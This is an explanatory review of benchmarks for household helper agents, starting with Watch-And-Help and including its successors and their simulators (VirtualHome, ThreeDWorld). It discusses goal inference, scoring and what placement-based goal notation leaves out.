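# Watch-And-Help and Later Benchmarks for Household Helper Agents

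## What the benchmarks ask a household helper to do

A household helper benchmark measures how well an AI agent helps a person with a chore in a simulated home. A program usually plays the person, moving a human-looking figure through the rooms, opening cupboards and carrying plates. The agent under test controls a second figure, which is supposed to speed up the work.

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the test that several later ones modify. It names the person Alice and the AI agent Bob. The conference slides (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) use the plainer terms "main agent" and "helper agent", which fit the later tests better. The main agent has the chore, and the helper is the AI system under test.

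### One episode from start to finish

Suppose the chore is to put two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table.

In the Watch phase, the main agent performs the task alone in one apartment. It might walk to the kitchen, open a cabinet, carry a plate to the table, go back for the second, and then search two more cupboards before it finds the glass. The helper takes no part, but it receives a record of this single performance (the successive states of the home and the main agent's action in each) and has to work out the goal from it. During training, the developers show the helper the true goal with each demonstration as a learning signal, but they withhold it in the test.

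In the Help phase, the simulator places both agents in a different apartment with a randomised starting state. The plates may now be in a cabinet at the far end of the home, and the glass somewhere else. The main agent's goal is still to have two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. At each step, both agents take one action at the same time, such as walking up to a metre, opening a cabinet or grabbing an object in view. The main agent gives no instructions and does not wait for the helper. It makes a new plan at every step from its latest observation, so once it sees that the helper has put a plate on the table, it has only one more plate to fetch.

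The episode succeeds as soon as two plates and a wine glass are on the table, whichever agent put them there. It fails if this doesn't happen within 250 steps. The helper is scored on how much sooner the episode ends than when the main agent works alone.

### Why the watching and the helping happen in different homes

Watch-And-Help sets its two phases in different apartments. If the apartment and layout stayed the same, a helper could do well by repeating the recorded actions, such as opening a particular cabinet and grabbing a plate, without understanding their purpose. In a new apartment those actions no longer work, because the cabinet is elsewhere and holds other things. Only the end state carries over, so the helper has to infer the goal behind a long string of actions and then plan for it from scratch. Puig and colleagues call these two abilities social perception and collaborative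 planning.

The split also makes a helper easier to debug. A helper can fail because it guessed the wrong goal and then pursued it competently, or because it had the right goal but searched badly or got in the main agent's way. Since the helper guesses the goal before it starts helping, a tester can compare the guess with the true goal directly. Puig and colleagues do this, and they also give the helper the true goal to see how much of the problem goes away.

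*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, counts this pairing as the benchmark's core innovation and describes it as "verifying understanding through collaboration". This is fair if "understanding" means having a goal close enough to the true one to act on. The Help phase cannot verify much more than that.

Watch-And-Help assumes that the main agent wants in the second home exactly what it achieved in the first, and it lets the helper watch a complete demonstration before helping. People rarely demonstrate a whole chore before getting help with it, so Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) drop the demonstration in *NOPA*. In their version, Online Watch-And-Help, the helper meets the main agent at the start of the chore and has to infer the goal while the work is under way. They consider this closer to what a robot would face in a real home.

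### The problem these tests stand for

An assistant can't directly observe a person's objective, so it has to infer it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this problem as a game between a human and a robot, which later writers also call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function the human might have, and has to learn the right one as play goes on. Because the reward is shared, both players benefit when the human teaches the robot.

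The household benchmarks keep the hidden objective but mostly leave out the teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this type in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the human player in their solutions chose actions partly to instruct the robot. The simulated main agent in Watch-And-Help plans only for its chore, so any clues its behaviour gives about the goal are unintentional. This makes the helper's inference harder than in the theory's ideal case, but it is probably also more realistic, since someone setting a table is not usually trying to show an observer what they want.

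Online Watch-And-Help comes closest to the formal game, and its reward can be written in one line:

$$R_H(s,a \mid \Gamma^t) = E_{p(g \mid \Gamma^t)}[\mathbb{1}(s=g)] - c_H(a)$$

Here $\Gamma^t$ is everything the main agent has done so far, $p(g \mid \Gamma^t)$ is the probability of goal $g$ given that behaviour, the indicator $\mathbb{1}(s=g)$ equals 1 if the current state of the home satisfies the goal, and $c_H(a)$ is the cost of the helper's action. Suppose the helper assigns a probability of 70% to "set the dinner table" and 30% to "set the coffee table". A fully set dinner table then gives it an expected reward of 0.7, before subtracting action costs. Watching longer may change these probabilities, so the helper has a reason to wait at first or to start with work that both goals require.

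### The vocabulary, on the same example

A *goal predicate* is a condition on the final state of the home, with a count of how many objects must satisfy it. Puig and colleagues write the running example as ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1. A goal in Watch-And-Help consists of two to eight such predicates. They refer to classes of object, so any two plates will do, and they don't specify the order of the work or the route taken.

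*Partial observation* means that an agent can observe only part of the home at any moment. In Watch-And-Help, an agent observes the objects in its own room, except those inside closed containers. The main agent has the same limits, so it spends much of an episode looking for things, and a helper can save it time. In Online Watch-And-Help, both agents observe the complete state of the home, and only the goal is hidden from the helper.

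An agent that cannot see everything needs a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over where each unseen object might be. In Watch-And-Help, an agent knows which objects exist but not where they are, and it begins with equal probability on every possible place. Suppose the wine glass could be in the drawer, the fridge or the cabinet, or on the counter, with probability 1/4 each. The agent opens the cabinet and finds an apple but no glass. The probability that the glass is in the cabinet drops to zero, and the probabilities for the other three places rise to 1/3 each. The apple's location is now certain. Every door the agent opens changes its belief, and a good search order reduces the uncertainty quickly.

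A *planner* is a program that takes a goal and a model of how actions change the home, searches through sequences of actions in that model, and picks a promising one. In Watch-And-Help, the main agent's planner draws one possible layout of the home from the agent's belief and treats it as true. It then chooses a subgoal, such as "put this glass on the table", and works out the steps: walk to the glass, grab it, walk to the table, put it down. The agent carries out only the first step, then looks again and replans. A planner can also control the helper.

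A *policy learned by reinforcement* does its heavy computation during training and needs little or no search at test time. A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network over many practice episodes so that it collects more reward. For one of their helpers, Puig and colleagues give a reward of 2 each time either agent satisfies a goal predicate and subtract 0.1 at every step, which encourages the network to finish sooner. Another of the original helpers combines the two approaches, using a learned policy to pick the next subgoal and a planner to carry it out.

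In psychology, *theory of mind* means attributing mental states to others. In this literature it has a narrower sense, inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour. In an example from the 2021 slides, the main agent walks back to a cabinet for an apple that the helper has already removed. The trip looks pointless to an observer who tracks only goals, but one who also tracks what the main agent has and has not seen can infer that it still believes the apple is in the cabinet. A helper that can reason this way could put the apple somewhere the main agent will pass.

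Watch-And-Help tests a helper's inferences about goals more directly than its inferences about beliefs. It compares the inferred goal with the true one, predicate by predicate, but has no such check for beliefs. Understanding the main agent's beliefs can affect the score only through the steps it saves. A helper can also infer the goal correctly without much of a model of the main agent's mind. The original goal-inference network takes the demonstration as input and feeds thirty classifiers, each of which outputs a count for one of the benchmark's predicates. No part of the network represents what the main agent believes. A high score on the Watch phase is therefore good evidence of goal recognition but rather weak evidence of a fuller theory of mind.

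### The later benchmarks and what each one changed

The later tests each alter something in this design, and the changes are easy to miss because the names are so similar.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced two later benchmarks in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) keeps the simulated homes and household activities of Watch-And-Help, but gives both agents the goal at the start and lets them send each other messages in natural language. Sending messages takes time, so unnecessary ones slow the agents down. ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) uses the same arrangement in a different simulator. Its two agents work from camera images and carry objects to a destination, and they can use bowls or baskets to move several at once. Neither benchmark has a helper in the strict sense, because the two agents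 are equals with a common task, and both test how well the agents divide it.

The other two benchmarks hide the partner's goal again, and they also hide what the partner is physically able to do. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC; Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) pairs the helper with partners such as a child who cannot reach high shelves or a wheelchair user whose path is blocked by furniture. The helper has to work out both the goal and the limits by watching. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also hides the main agent's goal and capabilities, and it adds a requirement that none of the others has: the helper should do only what the main agent cannot manage alone. Finishing the whole chore counts against the helper, on the reasoning that people dislike having their tasks taken over.

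| Benchmark | Year | Simulator | Goal hidden from the helper? | Messages? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help (WAH) | 2020 | VirtualHome-Social | Yes; one demonstration beforehand | No | Success rate and speedup |
| Online Watch-And-Help (O-WAH) | 2023 | VirtualHome-Social | Yes; inferred during the task | No | Speedup |
| Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) | 2023 | VirtualHome-Social | No | Yes, at a cost in time | Average steps to finish |
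| ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) | 2023 | ThreeDWorld | No | Yes, at a cost in time | Transport rate |
| Constrained Human-AI Cooperation (CHAIC) | 2024 | ThreeDWorld | Yes, along with the partner's limits | No | Transport rate |
| Smart Help | 2024 | AI2-THOR | Yes, along with the partner's capabilities | No | Success rate, with two measures of whether the help was needed and given |

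Speedup compares the number of steps the main agent takes alone with the number it takes with help. Transport rate is the share of target objects delivered before time runs out.

The fourth and fifth columns show that the helper can talk only in tests that give it the goal. None of the six lets a helper that has to discover the goal ask "Is this for the dinner table?", which is the first thing most human helpers would do. There is a decent reason for this, since a single honest answer could remove the inference problem that the silent tests are designed to pose. Still, a strong C-WAH result is no evidence that an agent can work out what someone wants, despite the name it shares with WAH. A strong WAH result doesn't show whether the helper would know when to ask.

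The benchmarks also set different time limits. WAH, O-WAH and C-WAH end an episode after 250 steps, with one action per agent per step. TDW-MAT allows 3,000 frames, and a single action takes several frames. CHAIC has the same limit as TDW-MAT for most of its tasks, while Smart Help ends an episode after 30 steps. Saving 20 steps can therefore mean quite different things in different benchmarks.

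## Choosing a simulator: VirtualHome's symbolic actions or ThreeDWorld's physics

A step means different things in these benchmarks partly because they run on different simulators. Watch-And-Help and its two direct successors use VirtualHome, where picking up a plate is one command that works whenever its conditions hold. TDW-MAT and CHAIC use ThreeDWorld, where an agent has to reach it with its arm and can drop the plate on the way back. Anyone building a test has to choose a simulator early because it determines which mistakes a helper can make.

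### VirtualHome, from written programs to two agents in one apartment

In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) wanted to write household activities in a form that a machine could execute. They paid crowd workers to describe everyday chores in plain English and then translate them into simple programs, using an interface adapted from Scratch, a programming tool for children. Each step has an action and one or more numbered objects. For example, the program for watching television is "walk to television 1, switch on television 1, walk to sofa 1, sit on sofa 1, watch television 1". The numbers make clear that it is the same television throughout.

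People skip steps when they explain a chore to another person, so the workers had to add the missing steps to their programs. Reviewers rated 100 of the programs and found 64% complete, 28% missing a minor step and 8% missing a crucial one.

The collection grew to 2,821 programs with 75 actions, but the simulator could play only the twelve most common: walk, run, grab, switch on, switch off, open, close, place, look at, sit, stand up and touch. Its characters moved through six furnished homes with about 357 objects each. For every action, the software worked out a target pose for the character and animated the movement towards it. The animation had flaws, such as carried items sinking slightly into the character's body, but these didn't stop an action from succeeding.

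A program could still fail because its steps didn't fit together or didn't fit the home. Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to turn written descriptions into programs, but only 35.5% of its programs ran in the simulator. Adding a reward for runnable programs raised this to 39.8%. Helpers in the later benchmarks can fail in the same way when they issue a command whose conditions aren't met.

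For Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues extended VirtualHome so that several characters could act at once, and named the result VirtualHome-Social. It has seven apartments, and the benchmark reserves two of them for the Help phase of its test sets. The main change for a helper is the *scene graph*, a symbolic description of the home. Each object is a node with a class, a state such as open or closed, a position and an identity number. Edges record spatial relations between objects, for example that plate 12 is inside a certain cabinet. Identity numbers stay the same throughout an episode, so an agent can tell two identical plates apart.

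Agents act by naming an action and an object's number, so "grab ⟨3⟩" picks up object 3. An agent can interact only with objects it can see, so its list of possible actions changes at every step and averages 167 entries. The platform also accepts finer movements, such as a small turn, and can supply camera images in place of the graph. A person can take over the main agent through a web page by clicking on an object and choosing an action from a menu. Puig and colleagues kept the same set of actions in Online Watch-And-Help.

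### ThreeDWorld and the Transport Challenge

*ThreeDWorld* (Gan, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) is a general physics platform that researchers also use for work on vision and sound. Like VirtualHome, it runs on the Unity game engine, but it doesn't use scripted animation for objects. Each object has a collision shape and a mass calculated from its volume and material, and a physics engine computes the result of any collision. The user's script sends commands, the simulation advances by one physics frame, and the script receives the data it requested.

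*The ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a household test for a single agent on this platform. The agent controls the Magnebot, a wheeled robot with two jointed arms that end in magnets. It has to find six to eight objects scattered around a house of six to eight rooms and bring them to a particular piece of furniture, such as the only bed. The agent receives its goal directly, so it doesn't have to infer the goal by watching someone. The challenge uses ten houses for training and five for testing.

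The robot can carry one object per arm. A container lets it carry more, but each room has only a 25% chance of holding one, so the agent has to weigh the steps spent looking for a container against the trips it would save. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the score is the transport rate.

At each step the agent receives a colour image, a depth map and a segmentation mask that labels each pixel by object. It can move forward half a metre, turn 15 degrees left or right, go to an object and grasp it, put an object in a container, or drop what it holds. Every action returns a status code, which may indicate that the target was too far away, the grasp failed, or the robot hit something heavy or started to tip over.

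Gan and colleagues tested five agents on 100 tasks in the unseen houses:

| Agent | How it worked | Transport rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure RL | One network, trained by reinforcement, chose every action | 0.12 |
| RL Exploration | A network chose each movement while exploring; rules and a path planner did the rest | 0.33 |
| Frontier Exploration | Picked a random unexplored spot, and a path planner drove there | 0.50 |
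| Active Exploration | A network picked the next spot so as to cover the map | 0.51 |
| Semantic Exploration | A network picked the next spot so as to find target objects | 0.52 |

The last four shared a rule-based plan. They looked for a container first, turned to the target objects once they had found a container or used 20% of their steps, and headed for the destination after using 90% of them.

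The largest gain came from using a planner to move the agent. Choosing the next spot with a trained network worked little better than choosing it at random, given margins of error of 0.01 to 0.03 on the last three scores. Gan and colleagues report that the RL Exploration agent explored well but repeatedly failed to grasp objects and often ran into obstacles. None of the five agents delivered every object.

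These methods date from 2021, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current system would do. They are more useful for showing that the score depends on moving and grasping, which caused much of the loss even though every agent knew the goal exactly.

### The same two plates in both simulators

Suppose an agent has to bring two plates from a kitchen to a table six metres away.

In VirtualHome-Social, the agent walks to the kitchen in six steps, at a metre per step, and opens the cabinet in one. The graph now shows plates 12 and 52. The agent grabs one with each hand (two steps), walks back (six) and puts each plate on table 31 (two). The task takes 17 of the 250 steps.

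The plates may be in a different cabinet, or the other agent may already have taken one. Watch-And-Help also reports that the helper accidentally blocked the main agent's path. If the agent tries to grab a plate that is too far away, the simulator doesn't execute the command and the step is wasted. But a valid grab always succeeds, and a held plate stays in the hand until the agent puts it down.

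The Transport Challenge's targets are objects such as vases, bowls and jugs, but its goal notation would express this job as "plate:2; table". The robot takes twelve steps to drive six metres and six more to turn one right-angled corner. It grasps the two plates, takes twelve steps to turn around, drives back and drops them. With no mishaps, this takes 52 of the 1,000 available steps.

Mishaps are likely, though. If a chair stands between the robot and a plate, the grasp fails and the robot has to approach from another side. If the robot bumps into heavy furniture on the way back, it can drop a plate and must then stop, find the plate and pick it up again.

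| Stage | Can it fail in VirtualHome-Social? | Can it fail in the Transport Challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a plate | Yes, if the agent searches the wrong place | Yes, for the same reason |
| Getting to it | Yes, if the other agent is in the way | Yes, if the robot hits furniture or a wall |
| Picking it up | Not if the plate is visible and close | Yes, if the arm can't reach or something is in the way |
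| Carrying it | No | Yes, a collision can knock it loose |
| Setting it down | Not if the agent holds it and is at the table | Yes, the plate falls from wherever the arm lets go |

ThreeDWorld isn't harder than VirtualHome at every stage. Gan and colleagues wrote in the platform paper that only a few ThreeDWorld objects could then be opened or otherwise altered, and listed cupboard-like objects with working doors and drawers as future work. Watch-And-Help depends on searching closed containers, so anyone moving it to ThreeDWorld needs to check first that the containers open.

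### Speed, repeatability and vision

One VirtualHome-Social process runs about ten actions per second. The Watch-And-Help protocol runs each of 100 test tasks five times, for a total of 125,000 steps if every episode reaches the 250-step limit. Simulating those steps takes about three and a half hours on one process, or 20 minutes on ten. A helper that takes five seconds per decision would spend about a week deciding over the same test, so the simulator is rarely the bottleneck when a large language model chooses the helper's actions.

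On a desktop computer with a GTX 1080 graphics card, ThreeDWorld ran at 850 frames per second without images, 380 with small low-quality images and 168 with high-quality ones. These figures are much higher than VirtualHome's, but they count physics frames, and a single arm movement takes many of them. Timing whole episodes would give a fairer comparison.

VirtualHome also has a faster simulator, Evolving Graph, for work that doesn't need images. According to VirtualHome's documentation, it runs entirely in Python and updates the scene graph without rendering anything. It supports some objects and actions that the Unity version does not, so a plan developed there may be impossible in the benchmark itself.

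Results should be easier to repeat in VirtualHome. A valid command has one outcome, and most of the variation between runs comes from the starting layout and from agents that plan by random sampling. Running several seeds, as Watch-And-Help does, accounts for both. In ThreeDWorld, a few centimetres' difference in where the robot stops can decide whether a grasp works, and a failed grasp changes the rest of the run, so testers probably need more runs per task. Saving the status codes also helps distinguish a helper that chose the wrong object from one that chose the right object but couldn't reach it.

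VirtualHome-Social offers both images and symbols, so the choice between them is partly separate from the choice of simulator. The original Watch-And-Help helpers used the symbols, which give the true class and state of every visible object. Switching to images adds a recognition problem. In the 2018 VirtualHome experiments, a network that watched two-second clips named the character's action correctly 70% of the time in homes it had seen in training and 31% of the time in new ones. Current vision models should do much better, but a helper that works from images can still fail in a new apartment because it misreads the scene.

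There is stronger evidence that ThreeDWorld's images are realistic. Gan and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures from different sources, then adapted them to seven sets of real photographs. Average accuracy was 0.76 after training on ThreeDWorld images, 0.78 after ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, and 0.63 after images from AI2-THOR, the simulator that Smart Help uses. But the Transport Challenge also gives its agents segmentation masks directly from the simulator, so its scores don't measure whether an agent can recognise a vase from pixels alone.

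### What a good score says about a robot

A good score in VirtualHome is evidence that an agent can decide which objects matter, where to look for them and how to stay out of the main agent's way, but not that it could physically handle those objects. A robot using the same planner would also need software to recognise a plate, reach it and grip it, and any of these steps could fail often enough to change which plan is best. For example, an agent that never drops anything loses nothing by carrying two glasses at once, but a clumsy robot might do better carrying one at a time.

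A good transport rate in ThreeDWorld shows somewhat more than a good score in VirtualHome, because the agent has dealt with blocked paths, limited reach and the consequences of collisions. Grasping is still idealised, since the Magnebot's magnets work on any target object and one "go to grasp" command covers the approach and the whole arm movement. Gan and colleagues wrote in the platform paper that ThreeDWorld was "not yet able to adequately support robotic simulation tasks". It is closer to real robotics than VirtualHome, but a high score doesn't show that a robot could clear a real table.

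Physics also makes a helper's score harder to interpret. A helper that scores badly in ThreeDWorld may have misunderstood its partner or dropped the plates. VirtualHome mostly rules out physical mistakes like these, so it is the better choice for studying goal inference. ThreeDWorld is better when the physical difficulty is part of the question, as in Du and colleagues' CHAIC.

### Versions and the state of both projects

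VirtualHome scores depend on the version of the software. According to VirtualHome's *Releases*, v2.3.0, the newest version listed in June 2024, added automatic generation of new homes, 50 more hand-made environments and enhanced physics, and fixed bugs in the existing homes. The extra homes help because a helper tuned on seven apartments may have overfit to them. Because of the physics changes and bug fixes, researchers should rerun the baselines before comparing a speedup measured in v2.3.0 with an older one.

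Recent work has not necessarily moved to the newer version. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to infer a person's goal from their actions, uses v2.2.4 for its household tests. The setup instructions for VirtualHome's own data-collection interface also use a v2.2 program, and in January 2025 the Japanese research institute AIST was still updating its extension of v2.2, which adds actions and cameras. For a new helper test that has to be comparable with published results, v2.2.4 is the safer choice for now.

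ThreeDWorld has largely stopped changing. By April 2026 its project page listed it as in long-term support, with only minor updates and bug fixes to come from its maintainer, Esther Alter. In January 2026 the newest entry in its *Releases* was v1.13.0, which dates from May 2024 at the latest. A platform that rarely changes suits a benchmark because scores from different years stay comparable, but a team that needs a missing feature will probably have to build it. According to its release notes, v1.13.0 may break existing code or change how it behaves, so anyone reproducing an older ThreeDWorld result should install the version that produced it.

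## Writing household goals as object placements, and what that leaves out

In any simulator, the benchmark's builder has to write the main agent's goal in a form that a program can check. Watch-And-Help uses a list of predicates with counts, almost all of which specify where objects should end up. This format makes it easy to generate thousands of tasks and score them without a human judge. But a home can match the list and still be in a state the person would object to.

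### The goal notation and the test that ends an episode

Puig and colleagues wrote thirty types of predicate and divided them among five household activities.

| Activity | Predicate types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the dinner table | 4 | ON(plate, dinnertable), ON(wineglass, dinnertable) |
| Putting groceries in the fridge | 7 | IN(apple, fridge), IN(juice, fridge) |
| Preparing a simple meal | 8 | ON(coffeepot, dinnertable), ON(apple, dinnertable) |
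| Washing dishes | 4 | IN(plate, dishwasher), IN(wineglass, dishwasher) |
| Reading a book with snacks | 7 | HOLD(Alice, book), SIT(Alice, sofa), ON(apple, coffeetable) |

The activities share many objects. Setting the table and washing dishes both involve plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses, and all seven items in the groceries set also appear in the meal set. An apple can belong in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, so a helper that sees the main agent pick one up learns little about the goal until it sees where the apple goes.

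A goal in the reading set might look like this:

HOLD(Alice, book):1; SIT(Alice, sofa):1; ON(apple, coffeetable):1; ON(juice, coffeetable):1

After each step, the program counts how many objects satisfy each predicate. Let $N_i(s_t)$ be that count for predicate $i$ in the state of the home at step $t$, and let $n_i$ be the number the goal requires. The episode ends in success at the first step, up to the 250th, where

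$$N_i(s_t) \ge n_i \quad \text{for every predicate } i.$$

All the conditions must be true at the same time. If the main agent puts the book down to fetch the juice, HOLD(Alice, book) becomes false again.

The "at least" sign is the natural reading of the rule, which requires only that every predicate be satisfied. Anyone who reimplements the test has to decide whether a third plate is acceptable when the goal calls for two. The stated range of two to eight predicates per goal probably counts each required object separately, because the sets for table-setting and dishwashing have only four types each, and Puig and colleagues elsewhere treat two plates as two copies of one predicate.

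### Training tasks and test tasks

The benchmark has 1,011 training tasks, each pairing a demonstration with a different home to help in. Puig and colleagues also generated 5,303 demonstrations in the five training apartments. These have no paired home, and developers use them only to train goal recognition.

The two test sets have 100 tasks each. Their goals combine predicates in ways that never occur in training, and the helping takes place in the two reserved apartments. In the first test set, all the predicates of a goal come from one activity, as they do in training. In the second, they come from two activities, so the main agent might put away groceries and wash dishes in the same episode.

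"Unseen goals" are only new combinations of the same thirty predicates, so a helper never has to infer a goal outside that set, such as putting a book on a shelf. The second test set is the harder test of generalisation, and the original goal-recognition network did clearly worse on it, probably because it had learned which predicates usually appear together.

### The five tasks of Online Watch-And-Help

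Online Watch-And-Help keeps the same notation but builds its goals from templates. The helper doesn't know which template a goal came from.

| Task | What the main agent wants | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set table | One to three each of plates, forks and one kind of glass (water or wine), on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Load dishwasher | Three to seven objects chosen from forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
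| Stock fridge | Three to seven objects chosen from salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare meal | One to three each of salmon, apples and either cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | One remote control, one condiment and one packet of chips, on the coffee table | 1 |

There are 661 goals in total. The 12 table-setting goals combine three quantities, two kinds of glass and two tables. The 315 dishwasher goals are the ways to pick three to seven objects from four classes when order doesn't matter (20 + 35 + 56 + 84 + 120).

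Puig and colleagues distinguish three things the helper may be unsure about: which objects the main agent needs, how many, and where they go. The uncertainty differs by task. Once the helper has seen two forks go into the dishwasher, it knows the destination but can't tell how many more objects will follow or what kind. In table-setting, after the first fork, plates and glasses will probably follow in equal numbers, but the helper doesn't yet know how many places will be set or at which table. Only the snack task uses the remote control, so the helper can identify that whole goal as soon as the main agent picks up the remote.

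This benchmark has 6,000 training episodes, a smaller training set of 300 for testing how well methods learn from little data, and 100 test episodes in two unseen apartments. Zhang and colleagues, who tested MindZero on it, say the same three uncertainties help make the household setting difficult.

### Mess and open cupboards

The program checks only the goal predicates, so a helper could empty several cupboards onto the kitchen floor while looking for a wine glass and still succeed, as long as the glass reached the table in time.

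Closing cupboards is a good example of this gap. Closing a door takes a step and satisfies no predicate, so a planner that searches for the quickest way to the goal leaves doors open. To make the main agent behave more like a person at home, Puig and colleagues added a rule to its planner. The agent closes a container if it finds nothing useful inside, or once it has taken out or put in everything it needs to. They report that the rule had the intended effect. The reward for the helper they trained by reinforcement learning did not encourage closing containers.

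Puig and colleagues found that a helper acting at random sometimes sped up the task, mainly because it opened containers, which let the main agent see inside them. On average, the random helper made no statistically significant difference.

NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built for the online version, has a partial remedy for unnecessary changes to the home. When it chooses its next subgoal, it penalises any extra difference from the home's starting state, so it returns a fork it picked up unnecessarily. Without the penalty, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes, but its speedup was only slightly lower. The benchmark scores helpers by speedup, so it barely penalises these changes. The starting state is also an imperfect standard of tidiness, because someone who left dirty plates on the sofa would probably like them moved.

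A tester can use the scene graph to measure some of this without changing the goals. With little extra work, they could count the containers left open and the moved objects that no predicate mentions, and report both counts alongside the success rate.

### Order and timing

The dishwashing goal is complete when the plates are in the dishwasher, even if the door is open and the machine is off. The notation has no condition for whether the plates are clean. Puig and colleagues note that VirtualHome-Social supports more predicates than they used, so they could have included some conditions of this kind.

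Order matters more when a goal mixes activities. Someone who washes up and then sets the table usually wants to eat off clean plates. A list that has some plates in the dishwasher and others on the table doesn't specify which plates go where or which task comes first. Such lists also have no deadlines, so juice that has been on the coffee table since the first step counts the same as juice that arrives just as the main agent sits down.

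*TaskGround* (2026) turns household requests into goals that a robot can carry out. A language model writes an ordered list of conditions, which can include CLEAN(table) and CLOSED(dishwasher) as well as placements. Fixed rules then add steps the model left out, such as closing a container after putting something in it, or cleaning a dirty surface before setting an object down. The container rule serves much the same purpose as the cupboard rule in Watch-And-Help, but *TaskGround* makes the closed door part of the goal, so a program can check it.

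### Which plate, and how to set it down

Accepting any plate suits the two-phase design, since a goal that named one particular plate couldn't be met in an apartment without it. Within one home, though, people care about particular objects. *EgoAsk* (2026), on teaching household robots about personal belongings, lists ownership, emotional value and special uses among the things a robot would need to know. Ownership can rule out some actions altogether, but a helper that served juice in someone else's favourite glass would still satisfy the predicate.

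The goal ON(plate, dinnertable) is vague because it is true wherever on the table the plate lands. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that people arrange household objects according to four considerations: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Watch-And-Help's notation can't distinguish an arrangement that satisfies all four from one that satisfies none. It also can't express a wish for an object to stay where it is. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) addresses this last case by making the decision not to place an object one of its two tasks.

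Two recent robot benchmarks consider how a task is done, and they score it differently. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) keeps a task's goal fixed and varies the person's preferences about how the robot should carry it out. It includes only preferences that people can express in words and a program can evaluate, so the scoring is automatic. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) uses both a computed score and human ratings. Its 22 scenarios cover tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, and participants rate an image of the final scene from 0 to 10 against stated preferences. They can give a low rating to an ugly table that meets every predicate, but because they see only the end result, they can't penalize a robot for spending ten minutes moving someone's things around.

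### What the person wants to do, and whether they want help

HOLD(Alice, book) and SIT(Alice, sofa) are the only two of the thirty predicates that a helper cannot satisfy for the main agent. If the helper picks up the book, the main agent can't hold it until the helper puts it down. The notation can therefore mark part of an activity as the main agent's own, but the benchmark does this only for reading and sitting. Online Watch-And-Help has no predicates of this kind.

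A person might enjoy laying the table, or be practising it after an injury, and would then want the helper to do something else. Smart Help comes closest to testing this, since it penalizes the helper for unnecessary help. But it judges whether help is necessary by the main agent's physical abilities rather than its preferences.

Both versions of Watch-And-Help also assume that the main agent wants help. The human experiments couldn't test this assumption because Puig and colleagues showed participants the exact goal and told them to finish as fast as possible, so nobody had a reason to prefer doing the chore alone. Participants then rated how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it.

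The goals can't change partway through either. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, criticise the original benchmark for keeping the goal fixed from the demonstration to the end of the helping. The formal model behind Online Watch-And-Help includes a rule for how a goal might change over time, but each episode in the benchmark still has only one goal.

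### The case for keeping placement goals

This narrow notation can reasonably be defended because it allows automatic checking. Two laboratories that check the same final state will get the same verdict instantly, whereas a human judge would have to look at 500 episodes for each helper. Automatic checking also makes it easy to generate tasks in large numbers, which matters for helpers that learn from thousands of demonstrations.

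The notation can also express some differences in taste. Puig and colleagues point out that some people set a table with water glasses and others with wine glasses, and a goal can specify either. The online version also varies the number of places and the choice of table. These preferences are modest, but the helper has to infer them from behaviour.

When a helper infers a goal incorrectly, a list of object placements shows which part is wrong. The list may have the right objects in the wrong place, or one plate too few, and each error suggests a different fix. A single rating from 0 to 10 gives much less information about what to fix.

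Placement goals are good for testing whether a helper can recognise what someone is assembling and speed it up, but success on them is poor evidence that people would like having the helper around. The notation could also cover more goals and still allow automatic checking, because a program can check whether a door is closed, a surface is clean or a mug is a particular one as easily as whether a plate is on a table, though enjoyment and unwanted help are much harder to add.

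### Goals that no list contains

Other projects start from what a person might say, and some of them still use object placements for scoring. *COOPERA* (2025) simulates people with intentions for different times of day. One simulated person wants a "playful and imaginative dinner preparation" with new recipes and flavours. The benchmark breaks this into tasks such as putting a tuna can on the mixer and a mustard bottle on a desk in the living room, and then into predicates such as ON(food, table), which capture very little of the playfulness. In another type of collaboration, the robot offers objects during activities such as a workout. A program compares the robot's predictions with what the person wanted by similarity of meaning, with a cutoff of 0.6. This is more flexible than matching predicates, but the result depends on the similarity model and the cutoff.

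*Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (2025) makes a smaller change. The helper knows the general instruction, a set of candidate objects and how many of them the person wants, but must find out which ones.

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* replaces the fixed list with goals described in ordinary language. The set of possible goals is unlimited and can change over time. Its method, GOOD, has a language model simulate users with different intentions and uses the responses to estimate the probability of each candidate goal.

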